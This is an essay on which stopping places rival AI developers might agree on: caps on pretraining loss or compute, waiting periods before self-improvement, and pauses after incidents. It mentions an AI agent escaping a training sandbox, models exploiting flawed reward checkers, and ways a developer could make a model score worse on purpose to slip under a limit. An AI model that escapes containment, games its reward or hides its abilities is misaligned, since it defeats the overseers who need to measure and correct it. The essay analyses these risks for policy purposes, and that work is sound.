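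Companies' AIs may also match humans at different parts of the job at different times. AI research needs both mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, GPT-6 Astra scores highest in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Some people have proposed a limit on unsupervised self-improvement, which would draw the line near this turning point without mentioning human level. Rivals would struggle to tell when one of them had reached that point. For example, OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in hours worked sometime between June and mid-August 2026, and the public found out in September, when the company chose to publish the figures.

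## Can a measured number take the place of human level?

In November 2026 OpenAI published another set of internal figures and suggested basing a limit on them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and agree on "common limits" based on this and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow.

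Eight days later, Altman and Brockman backed the same measure in OpenAI's post on limits to superintelligence. Constantin reports that they called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and gave three reasons why this measure would make a poor limit by itself. Two leading rivals were now publicly discussing how to measure a limit, but not yet where to set it.

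### What the number measures

The pretraining loss is a language model's average penalty for predicting text it hasn't seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As before, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

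OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss, though some news reports, including Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), gave them as perplexities. A perplexity can't be below 1, and a model would score 1 only if it predicted every token correctly with complete certainty. With the usual natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 converts to a perplexity of e^0.99 ≈ 2.69. The table converts the main values in Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is one divided by the perplexity.

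| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wrote that he didn't know what abilities would appear in the last range. He also expected the main methods of checking models for bad behaviour to work less well there.

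OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with more than two and a half years at the old one.

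The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the gains from that period's ordinary research then arrived all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the test, because newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though he notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small.

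Loss has some advantages over "human level" as a measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. A developer can also track the loss during training and stop the run before it passes a limit, whereas nobody can judge whether a system has reached human level until there is a system to test.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

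The strongest evidence against a limit on loss comes from OpenAI's models. Anthropic scored them on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
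| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 also went through large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught them to reason through problems before answering. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the likely minimum of what it can do, but not the maximum.

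Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to train models with a lower loss than GPT-4's, they could have nearly kept to the agreement until late 2025 while their systems learned to do far harder mathematics and programming.

The loss and the capability indices also sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the best scores on the capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss began falling much faster, while two capability indices kept to their earlier trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*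 (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output, which the loss wouldn't reflect because it scores one token at a time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much progress would escape a limit on loss. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was

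6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which also counts a little against Ord's worry.

If this held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that couldn't lower their loss would put more effort into later training. Ivanov isn't sure how well his result transfers to the leading companies. The cap wouldn't give rivals a place to stop, though some might consider half speed about right. Each laboratory would still see the other release much stronger models every few months, and would have to trust that its rival had improved them by permitted means.

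### Two scores for the same text

OpenAI and Anthropic also can't compare their losses directly. David Manheim explains in his forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a page of text, and each has a total penalty of 900 for the page. If one company splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other splits it into 1,250, the first model's loss is 0.90 and the second's is 0.72. The second model appears to be close to the range that Pachocki warned about, though it predicts the page no better than the first.

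Each company also tests on its own code. Faisal reports that Kaplan advises comparing the shapes of the two curves and ignoring their heights.

This problem has a fairly easy solution. An evaluator can test every model on the same text and divide the total penalty by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on any model's tokens. Ivanov's comparison of 19 models already makes this kind of adjustment. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think an independent body could build a shared test without much trouble (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). In reply to the criticism, OpenAI researchers said that the adjustment was not hard and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. Manheim was still unhappy that a rival would have to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair.

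Until somebody runs a shared test, outsiders can't tell which company a limit would stop first. The companies might agree on a number more easily before they know this themselves. But each has a strong reason to find out before signing, and the one that expected to be stopped first would probably ask for a looser limit.

### Scoring badly on purpose

Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a company whose model is near a limit on loss would want it to look worse at prediction than it is.

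Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. Its loss would then be infinite, because minus the logarithm of zero is infinite.

A less obvious trick would be to make a model put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token every time, and shrink all its other probabilities to 90% of what they were. This raises the loss by

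−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

A model with a true loss of 0.76 would score about 0.865, almost as high as GPT-4.5. The company could recover the full model at any time by ignoring the meaningless token.

An auditor who could read the company's code would catch both tricks. Other changes are harder to judge because they may have an honest purpose. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill gaps in the middle of a text, or it might add training data that happens to worsen the score. Larsen and colleagues think it could be unclear whether such changes count as gaming. Kaplan is more worried and argues that a company could change its training to worsen its score with almost no downside, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

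Manheim criticizes the proposal but thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst abuses, after which developers could amend the standard. They suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and train suspicious models further to reveal any ability the developer has hidden. Rival companies have rarely given anyone the access this would require, and a Chinese company might not give it to an American auditor.

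### What companies would do instead

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. Companies would have a reason to build smaller base models and get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with aims their developers didn't intend. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if the program that checks its answers has a flaw the model can exploit. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

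Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules its competitor proposes, but its data support at least part of this argument. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows that reinforcement learning can produce large gains at a constant loss, so companies under a cap would have good reason to rely on it. The extra risk is harder to estimate, because companies already use reinforcement learning heavily and would probably use more of it without a cap.

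Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties with his own proposal, and he wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a gap to fill, though they think it is a large one. Existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, and that AI could then help build still stronger systems without anyone breaking the cap.

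They conclude that a limit on loss "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". It would slow development for a while and get companies used to a common standard that they could later extend. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better training methods, since unused discoveries would otherwise pile up and allow rapid progress if the limit were lifted.

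Kaplan would keep sharing data on loss but add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies to check the results, including results for models that outsiders can't use. The added measures are closer than loss to what people fear about advanced AI, but they would be harder to turn into a single line, because developers would have to choose a threshold for each one and decide what to do when a model passed one and not another. They are also not easy to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

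### Counting operations

An older idea is to limit the computation used to train a model. A developer can count the arithmetic operations without testing the finished model, and inspectors can at least find the large buildings that house the expensive chips. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also has some precedent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than that number, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold.

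Anthropic has since built models far more capable than those of 2023, mostly without exceeding that number. Faisal reports that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of everyone else's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that the total was far lower in many cases and that people outside the company usually overestimated how much computation its models had needed.

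A fixed limit on training computation gets looser every year as training methods improve. If better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations will allow a system that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. Loss avoids this problem because a developer who trains more efficiently still has to report how well the resulting model predicts text. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who prefers loss to computation for this reason, though he isn't sure loss is the right measure either.

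Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post, still favours limits on computation, but he wants to restrain AI research as a whole and thinks it is a mistake to limit only the models a company trains. A limit on all AI research would cover the experiments that lead to better methods as well as the final training runs. Developers would have to agree on which of their work counts as research, and would again have to choose an amount of computation.

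### Would an agreed number hold?

The rule "no model with a loss below 0.70" does better than "no AI beyond human level" on two of the five tests drawn from Schelling's examples. It is short, once a document has specified the test text and the scoring method. Both sides can also see a breach if an auditor runs the test and announces the result to everyone, which would be necessary to keep a numerical limit from shifting. The auditor would have a definite number to announce, whereas a panel asked about human level would first have to decide what the phrase meant.

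The number does badly on the other tests. A loss of 0.69 differs from 0.70 only in degree, and there is no precedent for a developer stopping at a particular loss. A developer who passes 0.70 can also offer to stop at 0.69, which is just as good a limit. The difference is about 23 days of progress at the 2026 rate, so each request for a slightly looser limit would seem too small to fight over.

No value of the loss corresponds to human ability either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Giving people the same test wouldn't help researchers place human level on the scale, because a good programmer often can't guess the next few characters of a stranger's program but may still be able to write a better one. Pachocki lists the unknown floor of the loss as another difficulty. Some of any text is unpredictable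 even to a perfect model, but nobody knows how much, so the scale has no known end where developers would have to stop.

One number in the range does stand out. A perplexity of exactly 2 corresponds to a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, between the 0.68 and 0.70 where Pachocki expects new abilities. It is round, and it has the simple meaning of one coin toss per token. Negotiators who wanted a limit somewhere in that range might settle on it, much as the governments paying for UNRRA settled on 1%. But it is round only in OpenAI's units. A company that split the same text into 25% more tokens would have a perplexity of

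2^(1/1.25) ≈ 1.74

for an equally good prediction, and if everyone measured loss per character, the limit would be some other awkward decimal. Nobody has found anything special about a model's abilities at that point.

An announcement could make even an awkward decimal a focal point, as a treaty did with 150 kilotons. AI companies could make one through the White House Accord, which Altman connected to Pachocki's idea. Under the Accord, he wrote, laboratories had agreed to set standards for the safety of their systems. OpenAI's publication of its curve has already prompted one rival to respond, with Anthropic releasing its own twelve days later. If the companies jointly announced a limit of 0.70, they would settle on the same line.

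They would still have to keep to the limit, which would probably be harder than keeping to the one on nuclear tests. A leading laboratory held to 0.70 would know that better models were possible just above it, and would probably know how to build them. Iran's 3.67% enrichment ceiling was also well known and well measured, and Iran still exceeded it.

OpenAI's limits would also move by design. Commenting on OpenAI's post, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the milestones are real, because developers would have to wait at each limit until monitoring improved. But they would then have to agree on both the limit and when a milestone had been reached. They could easily disagree about whether a new monitor is good enough to count as "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", and the company that built it would usually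 be the one waiting to proceed. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone yet knows how to get strong evidence that proceeding would be safe.

Each year of restraint strengthened the tradition against using nuclear weapons, but developers who loosened their limit every year would come to expect the next loosening, and might start preparing for it early. They could reduce this danger with a strict rule that only a joint public announcement can change the limit. A company that went even slightly further on its own would then clearly be breaking the rule. The rule would require a body with the authority to make the announcement, and to refuse a company that claimed to have met the milestone and asked to continue.

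## Which other stopping places compete with human level?

By December 2026, people had proposed at least five places where rivals could stop, besides human level and a number on a loss curve. Most are easier to state than a loss of 0.70, and each makes human level a less obvious choice. Similarly, in the card experiments, the odd one out lost its advantage when the other names were famous.

### Stopping now

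In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. People who still want to stop immediately think a pause at human level would be harder, mainly because the systems would be so valuable by then.

They also doubt that human-level AI would do much for safety. AI tends to be best at tasks whose results are easy to measure, and gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. A laboratory that planned to slow down at the last moment would have to accept a sure loss of profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, so it would be tempted to decide that the disaster was unlikely. Pressure from shareholders may add to this temptation. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares soon dipped below their offer price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei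 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The earlier example with rising gains from racing points the same way, since restraint there took more confidence in the rival as systems improved.

Job losses might create the political will for a later pause, but a laboratory might need only months to go well past human level, and legislatures usually take longer than that to respond to unemployment.

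Stopping now is also easy to explain. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum post, argues that anyone who wants to coordinate a large number of people gets about five words. "Shut it all down" fits. A version that applies only if models show unprompted deception does not, because everyone who passes it on can adjust the conditions to suit themselves. A ban on training above some number of operations has the same weakness, since people will ask why the number isn't higher or lower. Suppose that each part of a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each retelling. After five retellings, a rule with one part is still intact 59% of the time, and a rule with four parts only 12% of the time:

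0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The post expects "Shut it all down" to lose to two other simple policies. One is "We must beat China", which becomes more convincing as it spreads, because American efforts to win give China a reason to race. The other is to let a single organisation do all AGI research and ban it everywhere else. Only a handful of people would then have to agree to stop, though the post accepts that they might get used to the danger and carry on. Racing therefore has focal points too, and they can be stated at least as briefly as those for restraint.

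The current level of AI capability keeps changing. A laboratory that releases another model can propose stopping at the new level, which is just as natural a stopping place as the old one. A freeze would also preserve the leader's advantage, which a follower would resent.

A limit at human level looks better than stopping now to people who want most of the benefits AI could still bring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits to medicine and science and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. A limit at human level would still allow many of those benefits, and its supporters think the gravest dangers lie beyond it. But this advantage over stopping now has shrunk, because on several readings of "human level" AI had already passed it by December 2026, and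 a laboratory that stopped now would already be past the limit.

### No superintelligence

The limit could also be set above human level. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would restrict companies little at first, since everything below superintelligence would stay legal, and a rival that crossed the line could hardly point to a later one as a place to stop.

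A line so high leaves little room for error, because a laboratory that misjudged its next model might not be able to undo the mistake. In the example with rising gains, no line could hold above a certain level, and many people expect those gains to be largest at superintelligence.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to turn the ban into rules that inspectors could check. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition bound by the following limits.

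| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Only in monitored sites |
| Research that advances frontier AI or undermines the inspections | Restricted |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit on chips backs up the limit on training. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden group with 16 of them would need

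10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the banned amount. It could pass the lower threshold in about two weeks.

These limits are far below superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, and they chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Existing models could stay in use. In practice, their ban on superintelligence is close to stopping now, and much stricter than most versions of a limit at human level.

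They restrict research because better methods would loosen this cap, like any other cap on computation. Suppose that each operation becomes six times as productive every year. A run of 10²⁴ operations would then match one of 10²⁶ today in

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

The draft combines a goal anyone can repeat with numbers only specialists would recognise. That may be sensible, because the public needs a reason to support a limit and inspectors need something to count. But the numbers are no more natural a stopping place than 150 kilotons was, and governments would have to set them by announcement. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change the numbers later, and they accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

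A limit at human level has a clear advantage over one at superintelligence because a laboratory that slightly overshoots human level may still have a system people can control. Superintelligence is also no easier to define, since defining it means deciding not only which people and which tasks to use for comparison, as with human level, but also how far a system must exceed those people.

### Keeping three properties apart

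Aguirre tries to avoid a single scale by describing AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would "close the gates" to systems that have all three, but developers could still build AI with any two. For example, a system might be brilliant at designing proteins and able to work alone, but useless for anything else. A general assistant might be highly capable but need a person to direct each step. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI and thinks they could provide most of what people want from AI.

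A rule against combining autonomy, generality and better-than-human ability comes closer than "human level" to the source of the danger. A calculator that beats everyone at arithmetic threatens nobody, but a system that can do almost anything better than people, without supervision, could replace them. A developer near the limit can comply by removing one of the three properties.

Each property is still a matter of degree. Aguirre's full AGI would match or exceed top human ability on all three, so his definition depends on the human yardstick too, and rivals would have three readings to disagree about. Suppose that 70% of reasonable readings put a system over the line on each property, and that the three judgments are independent. The share that put it over on all three is

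0.7³ ≈ 34%.

That is just over one-third, the level at which, given the payoffs used earlier, a laboratory could no longer rely on its rival to restrain itself. Developers could therefore disagree about whether anyone had crossed the limit even if a system looked clearly close to it on every property.

Autonomy would probably cause the most trouble. The leading models of 2026 are already general and beat experts in some fields, so compliance would depend on how much they do alone, which a customer can change with a few lines of code. Aguirre's enforceable rule is again a number, a hard cap on the computation developers may use to train and run a system. The cap on running a system would limit its speed and the number of copies, neither of which "human level" limits. He would build the caps partly into the chips.

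A limit at human level is shorter to state and more familiar than a triple condition. People can repeat it after hearing it once, but they may not mean the same thing by it.

### No self-improvement without people

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards a limit on how AI is built. On 21 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants common measures of how much research AI does alone, and rules on which automated processes should trigger immediate human review. The standards would not be licences, and each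 government would decide whether to put them into law.

The rule "No AI builds its successor without people" sounds like a difference in kind, because full autonomy means that no person takes part, and "none" is as clear here as it was for gas. But a laboratory could satisfy the rule with one employee who approves whatever the system proposes. Salami tactics would also work well against it, because human involvement can shrink a little with each model.

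Amodei addresses this difficulty in his essay of 30 November, where he describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum of activities. At one end are routine jobs such as filtering data, for which companies have used AI for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and that model the next, without anyone intervening or understanding what was happening. He proposes to separate the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

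A waiting period helps because rivals can disagree about how autonomous a research process is, but they all measure time the same way. The new model may do no capability research during the wait, and an inspector with access to the company's records could check this. Someone must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable and on which day training ended. The length of the wait is also arbitrary, since there is no particular reason to choose 60 days over 50.

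Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. The Straits Times interpreted the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Dario Amodei recommended as a sign of the pressure that investors and rivals put on such companies. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car. He calculates that if AI passes out of human control after six more generations, the waits will add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Amodei's recommended wait would add 360 to 540 days.

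Häggström assumes in his calculations that nothing else advances during the wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from a forecasting model, each with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
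| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it gives a company practice at waiting.

That practice may matter more than the delay. Schelling thought that a limit gains strength each time people keep to it, and no developer had a record of keeping to this one. But a company that respected every waiting period would still reach full self-improvement, only later. A waiting period could become a stopping place only if an agency were willing to extend it indefinitely.

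Supporters of human level can reply that what matters is the resulting system, regardless of who built it. Given enough time, a laboratory staffed entirely by people could build something far beyond human ability, which a capability limit would forbid but a rule about research methods would allow. Either rule could take effect first, since AI may automate AI research before it matches people at everything else.

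### Stopping when something goes wrong

Under a coordinated pause, developers test their models for dangerous abilities and agree that if one model fails, they will all stop the relevant work until they have adequate safeguards. An incident can also trigger a pause. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which the company gives as its argument for rules that bind everyone.

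An escape is a good trigger in one respect, because it resembles the yes-or-no event that two laboratories could detect separately and still rely on. A test score is less clear-cut, because somebody has to choose the score at which a model fails. The company that runs the test may also withhold the result, or avoid testing for things it would rather not find.

Shared pauses multiply false alarms as well. If five developers each test a new model and each test wrongly reports danger 5% of the time, the chance that at least one stops the whole industry is

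1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

With four rounds of testing a year, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is about 64%. Developers would soon want to investigate an alarm before stopping, and during the investigation no developer would know whether the others had stopped.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but thinks arguments over such decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Britain's AI Security Institute also found "significant limitations" in current methods of assessing risk, and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that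 companies use for AI research.

A limit at human level would not depend on evidence of danger. This is an advantage because tests can reveal a dangerous ability only once a model has it, and the first serious incident might be irreversible. A limit triggered by evidence of danger, however, would allow harmless progress to continue, and it would apply to a dangerous system that was below human level in most respects.

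### How the candidates compare

The table applies the five tests drawn from Schelling's examples. The entries are judgments, and someone who trusts inspectors more would rate several of them higher.

| Stopping place | Simple? | Discrete? | Can both sides see it? | Precedent? | No equally good line just beyond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Yes | Partly | Large training runs, perhaps | A failed call in 2023 | No |
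| Human level | In words | No | No | None | Partly |
| No superintelligence | In words | No | No | None | Yes |
| Never all three properties | Partly | No | Partly | None | No |
| No self-improvement without people | Yes | Only at full autonomy | Only from inside | A 14-day experiment | Yes |
| When a test or incident shows danger | Yes | Incidents are, scores aren't | If the company reports it | Pauses at OpenAI | No |

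Human level does worse on these tests than the limit on self-improvement, and no better than the limit on superintelligence. It is rated "partly" in the last column because a laboratory that passed human level could offer to stop short of superintelligence, which is a well-known line but just as hard to see. The appeal of human level is mostly in what it would let people keep, which the table doesn't cover. That could still matter a lot, because players in the disc experiments who could talk openly paid more attention to their shares of the money than to where the discs lay.

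### What governments have accepted

The United States has accepted no limit on AI capability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks, none of which sets a capability level at which a company has to stop. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

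The two-page accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It could still matter for a future limit, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and outside auditors could announce a breach.

Other American officials have spoken against stopping. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause," because "the Chinese won't pause". A player in a stag hunt who expects the other player to race reasons the same way. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing a White House official, that the American government also planned to urge other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. A joint limit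 would be hard to run without such a body.

Britain wants an international agreement but hasn't asked for a ceiling. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek common principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposal, now named the Manchester Compact, would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks. These demands are closest to the limits on self-improvement and to stopping after a warning. A rule that people must be able to intervene is categorical, at least in words, and applies to systems of any ability.

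Britain has put this agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This is risky because Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

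In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said in general terms that AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit rests on a difference in kind, and two rivals stated it together in public, but it restricts what AI may do without limiting how capable it may become. Chinese and Western scientists went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but they could not commit their governments. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

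These statements repeatedly use the phrase "human control" but never "human level". If officials from Washington, London and Beijing had to name a principle without conferring, control would be a better guess than capability. But control is vague, since an official can claim to control a system that he doesn't understand. Governments would have to define it in a way that an inspector can check.

### Rival lines or a series of fallbacks

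Having several good candidates makes it harder to settle on any of them. If two laboratories each choose independently among six equally prominent stopping places, they match one time in six. If one place attracts half of all choices and the other five attract a tenth each, they match

0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 30%

of the time. Advocates of restraint add to the difficulty when they criticise one another's lines in public. Häggström belongs to a camp that wants a leading laboratory to stop by itself and raise the alarm, whatever its rivals do. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China. Amodei rejects both. A minister who follows the argument could reasonably conclude that no line is obvious.

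Schelling's account of Indochina suggests a more hopeful view, in which rivals who lose one limit can fall back to the next if each differs in kind. The present, human level and superintelligence look like such a series. Preparing a fallback makes the first limit less frightening to break, but it could still be worthwhile. Suppose that without a fallback there is a 30% chance that somebody breaks the first limit, and that a breach always leads to an all-out race. With a fallback, a breach leads to a race only 40% of the time. The fallback then lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of a breach stays below

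0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

So a fallback can help even if it tempts rivals a good deal. But it has to be a line where people would actually stop, and two of the three lines in this series are hard to see. The order of the lines is also uncertain. If AI takes over AI research while it is still below human level in other ways, a laboratory that breaks the first limit could pass superintelligence before anyone agrees that it has reached the second.

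Lifland's fallbacks depend on what the other side does. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. This gives China a reason to negotiate, but each government would also have to judge how determined the other is, and a clear limit should remove that uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that beginning with domestic rules may be good. A country that had already kept to a limit at home would have some precedent to show its rivals. The United States would have little time to set one, because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give Chinese companies about six months to catch up.

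Rivals could also adopt several limits at once, on different things. A cap on training computation doesn't cover what a company does with a finished model, but a waiting period does. Neither covers an agent's escape, though an agreement to stop after incidents would. A company that broke the waiting period could not offer to stop at the computation cap instead, because it would already be bound by the cap. The Korean War had several limits of this kind, and the others held after China broke one by sending in its army.
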